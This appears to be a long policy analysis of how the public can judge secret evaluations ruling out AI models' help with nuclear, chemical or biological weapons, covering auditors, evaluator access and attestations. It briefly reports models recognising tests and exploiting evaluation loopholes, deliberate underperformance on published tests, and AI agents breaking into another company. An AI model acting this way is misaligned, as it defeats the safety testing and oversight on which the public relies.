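The last row describes an outsider who believes the testers are honest but does not know how good their test is. If the outsider considers the strong and the weak test equally likely, the rule-out lowers the estimated danger from 20 percent to 11.1 percent. An official who knows the test is strong can lower it to 5.3 percent. Both are reasoning correctly and nobody has deceived anyone, but the outsider's estimate falls only about 60 percent as much as the official's.

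The outsider could close this gap without seeing any test questions. The missing information is the catch rate, the share of dangerous models the test would detect. If the outsider had good reason to believe it was 80 percent, the rule-out would be as informative to them as to the official.

The testers may not know the catch rate either. To measure it directly, they would need models they knew to be dangerous, and they may have none. According to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Even someone with full access to a secret test might therefore have to estimate how much it would miss.

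### Claims against the speaker's interest

People reasonably give more weight to a statement that harms the person making it. A company that wants to sell a model has little to gain from announcing that the model might help a weapons program, so the announcement is hard to explain unless the company believes it.

Hiding alarms at random makes the rule-outs less credible but leaves the announced alarms as credible as before. In the example, with the strong test and honest testers, 16 dangerous and 8 harmless models set off the alarm, so a model with an announced alarm has a 67 percent chance of being dangerous. If the testers hide 30 percent of alarms at random, they announce alarms for an average of 11.2 dangerous and 5.6 harmless models, and the chance is still 67 percent.

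A claim is easier to believe when it goes against the speaker's interest. A rule-out usually serves the company's interest, so it gains no credibility this way, but the doubts a company publishes alongside it can. Anthropic's admission of doubt about its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 is easier to believe than the decision itself. Still, an admission that seems to hurt the speaker can also have benefits. A developer may want customers and investors to think its model is powerful, and a government agency may find that warnings help its budget. Outsiders have to ask what each speaker gains, and for companies that sell capable models the answer is often mixed.

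### Insiders can find errors too

Secrecy stops the public from checking a test, but people with clearances still can. Staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) can judge answers about warhead design that almost no outsider could. Counting the people excluded therefore exaggerates how much scrutiny is lost.

If ten outsiders each have an independent 10 percent chance of noticing a given error, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Two insiders with independent 40 percent chances would do almost as well, at 1 − 0.6^2, or 64 percent.

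The result for the insiders depends heavily on how independent they are. Two reviewers from one agency, trained in the same methods, may overlook the same things. If the second reviewer always misses what the first one misses, the chance stays at 40 percent. Many errors can also be found without secret knowledge. A statistician can see that three chemists are too few to support a firm conclusion about Mythos 5.1, but only because Anthropic published the number.

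Finding an error also does little good unless it changes the announcement. An outside scientist can publish the error, but an insider has to persuade superiors, some of whom may have approved the test, and could commit a crime by taking a classified dispute to a newspaper.

Officials may misuse their power to keep evidence secret. Aftergood's *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy* (2013) found that the principles of US classification policy under President Obama were too broad to give officials clear guidance on what to classify. It concluded that bureaucratic self-interest and public controversy are apt to shape their decisions. History News Network's *The Strange Politics of 'Classified' Information* describes classification as a way for federal employees to hide mistakes or inflate their own importance. Governments can also mislead by releasing only part of a secret file,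 as Dudding argues in the Yale Law Journal that the US government did with its 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq. This evidence concerns government secrecy in general and does not show that any agency has hidden a bad result from an AI test.

Secrecy may also help insiders to be frank. An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, argues that advisers are more likely to tell leaders unwelcome things if they can do so quietly. A weapons scientist might write "this answer would have saved us a year" in a classified report and something much vaguer in a public one. But frankness inside the agency improves the public claim only if the people who write the announcement act on what they read, and outsiders usually can't tell whether they did.

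Secrecy does remove people who would find errors, but how much this matters varies. It matters least when the errors are in secret physics and several independent insiders are looking for them. It matters most when the errors are in sampling, definitions or testing effort, which many outsiders could judge, and when one organisation runs the test, reviews it and announces the result.

### When publishing a test would weaken it

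Publishing a test can make it less accurate. If the questions and answers are on the internet, they may end up in the next model's training data, and that model can then answer correctly without having the ability the test was meant to measure. This causes false alarms. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the published questions while leaving the ability intact, so that the test wrongly rules the ability out. The answer key itself can be dangerous too.

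A secret test should therefore be compared with the best test that could safely be public. In the example, suppose an open substitute would catch only 30 percent of dangerous models. An outsider who knew this would put the chance of danger at 16.3 percent after the open test ruled it out. An outsider who was unsure whether the secret test caught 80 or 30 percent would put the chance at 11.1 percent after that test ruled it out. The secret test would therefore deserve more belief, even from someone who could not see it.

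The argument justifies withholding the questions and answers, but little else in the file. A weapons program would rarely gain anything from learning which model version the testers examined, how many hours they spent, how many specialists took part or whether any of them disagreed. These facts would help outsiders estimate the catch rate. Vishwarupe and colleagues likewise want developers to list each claim, say what evidence is needed to check it, and justify whatever they withhold, but do not ask them to release dangerous material.

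### How much open tests can carry

Because a poor score on open, harmless tasks already supports a rule-out, it leaves outsiders less dependent on the quality of the secret test.

Suppose a poor score on open tests lowers the chance of state-level uplift from 20 to 5 percent. If the agency then honestly reports that a secret test ruled out such uplift, the chance falls to 1.2 percent with a strong test or 3.9 percent with a weak one. For an outsider who doesn't know which test the agency used, the two estimates differ by less than 3 percentage points, compared with 11 in the original example.

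The same calculation is less reassuring for a model that scores high on open tests. If a high score raises the chance to 40 percent, a strong secret test lowers it to 12.9 percent, but a weak one lowers it only to 34.1 percent. Outsiders can therefore rely most on open tests for models that hardly need a secret test, and have to rely more on evidence they can't see for the most capable models.

This is also why the strict rule proposed by Vishwarupe and colleagues suits a scientific conference better than a legislature. A conference can decline to treat an uncheckable claim as a finding and wait for better evidence. A legislator deciding whether to restrict a model has to use some estimate of the danger. Ignoring an honest secret test would leave that estimate at 20 percent when 11 percent is more accurate, but using the official's 5 percent would be equally mistaken.

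### Experiments on secrecy and trust

People who hear a secret claim seldom calculate how far to trust it. Psychologists have found that they sometimes treat secrecy itself as a sign of quality, using it as a heuristic, or rule of thumb, in place of a harder judgement. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested this in three experiments on US foreign policy, reported in *The Secrecy Heuristic*.

In the first experiment, 97 Americans recruited online acted as State Department advisers and rated whether the United States should support four foreign politicians. *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), a press article about the study, describes the design. Participants read one good fact and one bad fact about each politician. The researchers told some of them that the bad fact was secret and the good one public, and told the others the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, support averaged 2.53 when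 the bad fact was labeled secret and 3.01 when the good one was, so people gave the same fact more weight when it was labeled secret.

In the second experiment, 56 students read two real policy papers from the 1990s about a sale of fighter jets from Belarus to Peru, one by the State Department and one by the National Security Council, which advises the president. Students rated the quality of the Council's paper 8 out of 11 when they believed it had once been secret and 6.89 when they believed it had always been public. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, a blog post on intelligence analysis, reports a smaller aggregate difference, 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public.

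The third experiment also asked about decisions. Participants read a 1978 Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan and learned that officials had used it. The researchers wrote in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* that people who thought the memo had been secret found it more accurate and useful, and considered the Council's actions wiser.

These samples were small, and none of the experiments concerned AI or weapons tests. The participants could also read the supposedly secret material, which put them closer to an official or legislator in a classified briefing than to a newspaper reader who hears only a secret assessment's conclusion. If the effect carries over, the people who are allowed to see a secret assessment may overrate it. They may also neglect open evidence. A US commission on secrecy chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan noticed this habit in government,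 and found that in a culture of secrecy "that which is not secret is easily disregarded or dismissed", as quoted by History News Network.

Visible gaps in a document can have the opposite effect. *Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2021) examined beliefs about TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded off New York in 1996. Investigators blamed the fuel tank, but a conspiracy theory holds that the government covered up a US Navy missile strike. The researchers recruited 2,524 people online and gave some of them three official documents supporting the fuel tank explanation. Others received the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, as if officials had removed text. A control group read old recipes.

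On a scale from 1 to 6, where higher numbers meant more belief in the conspiracy, people averaged 2.32 after reading the clean documents, 2.52 after the ones with black boxes and 2.60 after the recipes. The share who leaned towards the conspiracy theory was 18, 24 and 26 percent. The clean documents persuaded some people, and the black boxes cancelled most of that effect. Loss of interest does not explain the difference, since both groups given documents spent almost five minutes on them. People already inclined to believe in conspiracies were not especially sensitive to the boxes.

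In a second study, the researchers told readers that the government had made the redactions to protect aviation safety and national security. Readers of the redacted version still believed in the conspiracy more than readers of the unredacted one, though this time both versions lowered belief compared with the control group. The redacted document was less persuasive than the unredacted one in both studies, but neither study found that it made people more suspicious than giving them no document.

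The difference between the clean and redacted versions was modest, at 0.15 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues think that real redactions, which remove actual content, would have a larger effect, but they did not test this. A plane crash that happened decades ago also has little in common with a forecast of what an AI model could do. The finding most likely to apply to AI assessments is that readers treat a visible gap as information about the person who made it.

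Official statements can reassure people even when they can't check them or learn who made them. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), a study based on two survey experiments, found that statements from unnamed officials can increase public support for military force because people infer that the policy is succeeding.

An anonymous official who tells a reporter that a model "did fine" in classified tests might reassure people without giving them any way to judge the tests.

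Secrecy itself may bother people less than these results suggest. For *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick surveyed 3,000 US adults in three experiments in 2018. Participants read about invented foreign crises in which the US government intervened either openly or secretly. They then learned whether the intervention had worked. They had only a weak preference for openness and cared far more about the outcome. But when an assessment rules out that an AI model could help with a weapons attack, the public seldom sees an outcome that would show whether it was right. If no attack follows the model's release, the model may have been unable to help, its safeguards may have worked or nobody may have tried.

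The reason for secrecy matters too. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, another survey experiment, found that people generally dislike secret negotiations but accept them more readily when governments are protecting sensitive information than when they are avoiding criticism at home. This suggests that people would more readily accept an agency withholding warhead data than one withholding the number of its testers.

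However, more openness does not reliably increase trust. In the two experiments reported in *Latent transparency and trust in government*, reminding Americans of their right to request government records did not raise their trust in agencies, and sometimes slightly lowered it. An agency that disclosed more about its AI tests might not be trusted more, even if it deserved to be.

### Whom the public wants to test AI

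Americans tend to prefer independent experts to the government, and the government to the companies, as testers of AI safety. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 72 percent of respondents to a Gallup survey said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, while 48 percent said the government should and 37 percent said the companies themselves should. Public Citizen (2026) dates the survey to September 2025. The percentages total more than 100, so many respondents evidently wanted more than one kind of tester.

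The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed people on the broader question of who should decide how such systems are developed. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations all ranked above technology companies.

Two polls from June 2026 came closer to the subject of weapons tests. For one of them, *AI Toplines* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters. After reading arguments on both sides, 59 percent supported government tests for national security risks, including help with biological weapons and nuclear attacks, and 23 percent opposed them. When asked to choose, 65 percent preferred required government review before release and 22 percent voluntary review. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported required review.

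The other poll, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), found that 89 percent of 1,690 adults wanted companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share wanted independent review before release. Only 9 percent thought AI companies proposed rules mainly to protect the public. But when asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56 percent said they did not know enough to have an opinion, 30 percent chose the government and 14 percent chose Anthropic.

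That large undecided group is a reason to interpret the other figures cautiously. People can have firm views about who should test AI without knowing who tests it now or what the tests involve. They can also prefer the government to the companies without having confidence in it. In a 2026 CBS News poll, most Americans doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI.

Federal practice differs from what most respondents wanted. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary. CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the administration had finished its testing framework by early August but kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the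 results or say whether a company took part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to publish the framework. The standards that models must meet are also secret, so outsiders cannot estimate what the tests would miss.

The questions in these polls did not mention that weapons test results may be classified. The public wants both independent experts and published results, but for nuclear tests in particular these wishes conflict, because an expert could see the evidence only by accepting a legal duty not to reveal it.

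## Cleared auditors

A cleared auditor is independent of both the developer and the deciding agency and has the clearance needed to see the secret evidence. The auditor examines the tests behind a rule-out and tells the public whether those tests support it. The public still cannot see the tests, but no longer has to rely only on the people who ran them. NNSA's experts and the members of the TRAINS Taskforce also hold clearances, but they test models for the government, so they can't independently check that work.

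An audit is less informative the more readily the auditor approves weak tests. In the earlier invented example, an outsider who thought a strong and a weak test equally likely put the chance of danger at 11.1 percent after a rule-out, while an official who knew the test was strong put it at 5.3 percent. If an auditor approves every strong test and a share *q* of weak ones, the outsider's estimate after an approval is (4 + 14*q*) / (76 + 86*q*). An auditor who rejects every weak test brings the estimate down to 5.3 percent. One who approves half of them brings it down only to 9.2 percent, about a third of the way, and one who approves all of them leaves it at 11.1 percent.

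### From choosing the auditor to publishing the findings

Whoever chooses the auditor can choose a lenient one. A company can approach several firms and hire the one with the mildest questions, and an agency can pick a retired official who helped to design its tests. Financial and other business ties matter too. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside the laboratory. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar standard, that evaluators should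 hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. The Accenture arrangement is hard to reconcile with that standard, though Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for funding are unsettled.

The government decides who can become a cleared auditor. In the United States, a federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor a person for a clearance, and an agency decides whether to grant it. The Department of Energy normally grants clearances for Restricted Data, so for NNSA's tests of Claude, the department under review would decide who could review it. A clearance also gives its holder access only to the files needed for an assigned task, and officials define the task. An agency that disliked a candidate could refuse the clearance, or take so long over it that someone else got the job. The candidate would have little recourse, because the Supreme Court wrote in *Department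 of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance and that courts should be reluctant to second-guess the executive branch's decisions about them.

Holders of secret evidence can still limit what a cleared auditor sees. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on practices at the industry body's member companies, distinguishes several kinds of outside assessment that differ greatly in how much they can reveal. Assessors may read the developer's test design and reasoning, repeat the developer's tests, or apply their own methods. Reading the design can show that a test measures general microbiology knowledge instead of the ability to make a weapon, but it can't catch mistakes made while running the test. Repeating the test can catch those mistakes if the assessor has a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules.

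To audit a nuclear assessment, the auditor would need permission from both Anthropic, which controls the model, and NNSA, which controls the questions, the answers and the facility where experts can grade them. Anthropic's permission alone would be of little use, because the company has only summary figures from NNSA. To estimate the assessment's catch rate, the auditor would also want the discarded results, the number of hours testers spent and the prompts they tried without success, which the final report may leave out.

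Officials have to read the auditor's text before publication, because a careless sentence could reveal a weapons secret. This review also lets them delay or weaken an unwelcome finding. An agreement can reduce that danger by letting officials remove secret facts but not change conclusions, and by letting the auditor object publicly to a removal. An objection is less persuasive when the removed passage is classified, because the auditor could commit a crime by describing it in convincing detail.

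After the audit, the public receives a signed statement or an edited report. If it doesn't disclose who chose the auditor, what the auditor saw and who edited the text, readers can't estimate *q*.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun to try something similar for commercial secrets. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access". Later that month six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the signatories pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

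The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed over who would control the findings. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, and that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. One difficulty is that information a company considers valuable intellectual property may also matter for judging a model's risk.

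On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio in the lowest. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The blogger thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

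| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with equipment, office space and nearly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No company veto; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Narrow review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
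| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they speak to | Two reports; OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models act as intended | Six weeks; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

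SecureBio, the only evaluator in the table that works on weapons, has the weakest right to publish. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous Risk Report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving the group more access and wider publication rights after the current review. Until then, if SecureBio found that the evidence did not support the decision on CB-2, Anthropic could refuse to let it publish that finding. None of the four first-phase projects at OpenAI concerns help with weapons. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and METR studies misbehavior in one large training run.

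METR has shown that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still criticize it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model had too small a sample and revealed little about the overall risk. The review concerned AI research, not weapons, but a useful auditor has to be able to publish findings like these. However, Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence that was not public, and METR stated that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

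At OpenAI, the dispute is over assessors' access to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with employees who contact it without prior approval. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and said that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

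Employees may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, two of whom believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. A weapons scientist would face far stricter rules, and even with a cleared auditor could discuss only what officials had decided the auditor needed to know.

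Time can limit an audit as much as secrecy can. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. An auditor of classified tests could face as much material, and could use such agents only on computers the government had approved for those secrets.

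### Proposals for formal audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a profession of private auditors who verify what AI companies say about safety and security. They define four AI Assurance Levels, and at each higher level the auditor takes less on trust from the company. They describe level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend it for frontier AI generally. For the most advanced developers, they recommend level 2 as a near-term goal, with more access to private information and a broader look at the company. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter, but they say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

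The levels describe an auditor's relationship with a company, but a nuclear rule-out also depends on a government agency. An auditor who reached level 4 at Anthropic would still have to accept NNSA's summary figures on trust. A weapons assessment that uses the scale would therefore need two grades, one for the company's evidence and one for the agency's. "Level 2" on its own could make an audit sound thorough even if the auditor was not present for the decisive test.

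Several of the proposed safeguards would also work for classified audits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, companies to offer standard terms so that they cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and people to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees auditors of public companies. They argue that auditors should state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding should lapse when those conditions change, since readers would learn very little about Mythos 5.1 from an audit of NNSA's tests of Claude 3 Sonnet.

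Developers also restrict access because they fear what an outsider might leak or lose. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute. The report draws on three workshops and 39 experts in all, and Google supported the work. It lists seven security risks, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the job ends. It rates each risk for six kinds of access, from sending the model questions to inspecting its internal workings and training data, and proposes controls for developers and evaluators.

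RUSI's study covers private evaluators of closed commercial models but not government regulators, so it deals with only half of the problem that a cleared audit would pose. The company would want to protect its model, and the government would also want to protect its assessment questions. Time limits and need-to-know rules are sensible ways to prevent leaks, but they also hinder auditors, who often find flaws in files they had no reason to request. An agreement could allow for this by letting the auditor draw some files at random from a complete index.

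The plan that deals most directly with classified tests concerns cyberattacks, not weapons. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the secret benchmark for AI models' cyber abilities and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this leaves no outside experts to catch errors. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These are private, usually nonprofit organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

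The plan solves some of the practical problems of a cleared audit. The centers already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they do not depend on fees from AI developers because their agreements restrict outside work. However, they do depend on government funding, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint the assessors. Liu counts the centers' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. Those relationships would help the centers start quickly, but they weaken the centers' independence, particularly at the Institute for Defense Analyses, where the NSA sponsors the communications and computing center.

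The overlap would be even greater in nuclear matters. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the laboratories that know the most about American warheads, are themselves federally funded centers sponsored by NNSA. They would be the natural source of people both to test a model and to audit the test. A center with a different sponsor would be more independent of NNSA, but it would have to borrow or train nuclear weapons designers.

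### What state laws can require

State law can't replace a federal clearance. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also publish how they use outside assessors. The act lets them redact material to protect national security or comply with federal law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without revealing what it protects, and keep the full text for five years.

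An auditor working under the law of California, Illinois or any other state would face the same barrier. The Atomic Energy Act and the presidential order on classified information control who may see the evidence, and no state can change either. A state can order a company to open its files, but not to show classified material to someone without clearance. Some state officials hold clearances, mainly for counterterrorism work, but federal agencies grant those clearances and decide what the holders need to know.

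A state audit could still be valuable for chemical and biological rule-outs, where the company holds most of the evidence and much of it is dangerous or commercially sensitive but not classified. The auditor could read the experts' conversations with Mythos 5.1 and judge whether the experts' ratings were fair. A state audit could add little on the nuclear tests.

### Three earlier reviews of secret programs

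Governments have let outsiders review secret programs, and three of these reviews show what a cleared auditor could achieve. The first two concern surveillance, so they show how the arrangement works but not how hard it is to judge a weapons test.

In 2014 the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported on Section 702, the law that lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. The Board is part of the executive branch, and the president appoints its five members, whom the Senate confirms. They read classified files and asked the intelligence agencies to declassify more facts so that they could explain the program publicly, and the agencies released many of them. The Board found the core of the program lawful and valuable, and counted about 30 cases in which the program had provided the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots.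 It also warned that some aspects came close to being constitutionally unreasonable. Members who disagreed about how much further to go published separate statements.

For an AI rule-out, the declassification would matter most. The Board got more of the evidence made public so that critics could dispute its reasoning, instead of only announcing that the evidence had satisfied it. An auditor of NNSA's tests could likewise ask the agency to release harmless facts, such as the number of testers and the hours they spent.

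But in January 2025 President Trump removed the Board's three Democratic members, leaving too few for it to act as a board. A reviewer inside the executive branch can lose the power to report even when no one disputes its findings.

Britain's Bulk Powers Review took only months. While Parliament was debating new surveillance law in 2016, the opposition asked for an independent review of whether the intelligence agencies needed to collect data in bulk. The government gave the task to David Anderson, a barrister who already reviewed the country's terrorism laws. He assembled a small team with the highest clearances: another barrister, a former senior technologist from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and a former senior police investigator. They examined about 60 case studies along with internal documents, and asked whether the agencies could have got the same results by other means. Anderson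 found a proven case for three of the powers, and a distinct but not yet proven case for the fourth, which involved hacking equipment in bulk.

That separate verdict on the fourth power made the report more believable, because a reviewer trying to please the agencies would have approved all four. The team's mix of skills is also worth copying. A technologist from GCHQ knew where to look but had an obvious tie to the agency under review, while the barristers were used to testing other people's claims.

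The closest precedent for nuclear weapons is JASON, a group of independent scientists, mostly academics, who hold clearances and advise the US government. NNSA has asked JASON to review the weapons laboratories' work, and JASON has written classified reports with short unclassified summaries. In 2006 it examined how long plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, remain reliable as they age. JASON concluded in its public summary that most types have credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. Readers without clearance could therefore learn an important quantitative conclusion from people who had not produced the underlying work.

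A summary can also start an argument that the public can't settle. In a 2009 summary of its review of programs to extend the life of existing warheads, JASON said that the programs could continue for decades without any expected loss of confidence. The directors of the weapons laboratories later told Congress that they had strong reservations about the study. Because the full report was classified, outsiders could see that experts with the same access disagreed, but not why. Even so, they knew more than they would have learned from a single agreed statement.

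JASON has also given its sponsors unwelcome news. In a public letter in 2019, it complained that research on plutonium ageing had received too little priority over the previous decade. The same year, the Pentagon office that managed JASON's contract ended the contract, and JASON survived with help from NNSA, one of the agencies whose work it reviews.

All three reviews examined programs that changed slowly. JASON could spend a summer on plutonium that would be much the same a year later. Anthropic released several major models between June and September 2026, and no cleared panel could review each one in that depth before release. A panel could instead review the testing method, perhaps once a year, including how the testers choose questions, how long they try and what result would make them raise an alarm. A shorter check could then establish whether the testers had followed that method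 for a particular model.

### Objections

Too few people may be qualified to do the work. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, even when no classified material is involved. Most people who also understand warhead design work for the weapons laboratories or have retired from them. JASON suggests that the shortage is less severe than it looks, because university physicists with clearances can check a laboratory's reasoning without having designed a bomb. A team can also divide the work. A statistician can judge the sample size, an AI specialist can judge whether the testers got the model to perform as well as it can, and one or two former designers can check the grading.

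Each additional organisation that holds secrets can also leak them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information separate even inside the organisation (METR, 2026). For classified evidence, the auditor can avoid this risk by working only in government facilities and taking no files away. That slows the work and leaves the agency in control of the workspace, but NNSA is unlikely to agree to anything else.

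Capture is harder to prevent, because an auditor who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Long contracts with a single agency make this worse, as do careers that move back and forth between the agency and the auditor. A legislature could reduce the temptation by fixing the auditor's term and budget in advance and by having someone other than the agency appoint the auditor. As with insiders, a second auditor would help only if the two were independent. In the example above, if two auditors each independently approved half of the weak tests, approval by both would lower the outsider's estimate to 7.7 percent. If the second auditor always followed the first, the estimate would stay at 9.2 percent.

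The government can also withdraw a clearance. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, after a hearing on charges that included his opposition to developing the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death. An auditor who knows of the case may soften a finding even if no one makes a threat.

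No contract can fully remove officials' power to end an auditor's access, since the president controls most classified information. Congress could still require the agency to give the intelligence or armed services committees written reasons whenever it ends someone's access, and to let the rest of the audit team carry on. The auditor could also promise to publish a short statement on fixed dates, whatever the findings. If officials then ended the auditor's access, the public would notice that the next statement was missing.

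## Attestations and redacted reports

After reviewing the secret evidence, a cleared auditor can sign an attestation, a public statement of what that evidence supports. Alternatively, whoever holds the evidence can publish the original report with its sensitive parts removed. Readers of an attestation have to trust that the auditor looked carefully and described the evidence fairly. A redacted report lets readers see some of the evidence for themselves, but they have to guess what the missing parts contain. Whoever makes the cuts often also ran the tests, and can mislead readers just by choosing what to remove, as critics say the US government did when it published part of its 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq.

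"Attestation" is also a technical term for a test record that a computer signs cryptographically. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that none of the three cloud vendors it examined signs evaluation results this way.

### A weak and a strong attestation

Suppose a government agency has run secret tests on Kestrel 3, an invented AI model, and a panel of outsiders with clearances has reviewed them. The panel could publish this:

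> Independent experts with the necessary clearances reviewed the classified testing of Kestrel 3. They found no evidence that the model gives meaningful uplift to nuclear weapons programs.

An attestation of expert review can be entirely true even if the experts spent one afternoon reading slides about an earlier version of the model that refused most of the questions. Brundage and colleagues found that real system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods.

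To judge the rule-out, a reader would need to know:

- which version of the model the testers used, because the company may have released a later and more capable one
- whether its safeguards were on, because a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is
- what question the testers asked, since help for a novice is different from help for a trained weapons designer
- how much effort they put into drawing out the model's abilities, in people, hours and tools
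- what threshold they applied, and when they fixed it
- how confident the witnesses are
- whether any witness disagreed, and why
- what the agency or the company did not show them
- who paid them, and what other ties they have to the people they reviewed

The item about unseen evidence covers unreported tests as well as locked files. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report AI tests, asks testers whether they ran evaluations on earlier versions of a model and never reported them. A witness who sees only the tests the agency chose to write up cannot know how many others it ran.

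A stronger statement about the same invented model might read:

> The agency tested the version of Kestrel 3 dated 4 March, after the company had removed its refusal training and content filters. The panel did not examine the version the company released on 2 April. The agency asked whether the model could save a state program that already employs weapons physicists at least six months on any of eight technical problems. It gave the panel this threshold in writing before testing began. Five former weapons designers and three specialists in language models worked with Kestrel 3 for a total of 640 hours. The graders found that it would have saved one to three months on two problems and less on the other six. Four of the panel's five members put the chance that the model meets the threshold at about one in ten. The fifth puts it at one in three, because the testers did not connect the model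 to simulation software. The panel read every graded answer and a random tenth of the other conversations, but officials did not show it the intelligence assessment behind the choice of the eight problems. Congress funds the panel through a fixed budget. Two members worked for the agency until 2019.

The long version lets outsiders estimate how good the test was. It looks worse than the short one because it reveals a dissenter, an untested release and an intelligence assessment that nobody on the panel has read, but the short version could conceal all three.

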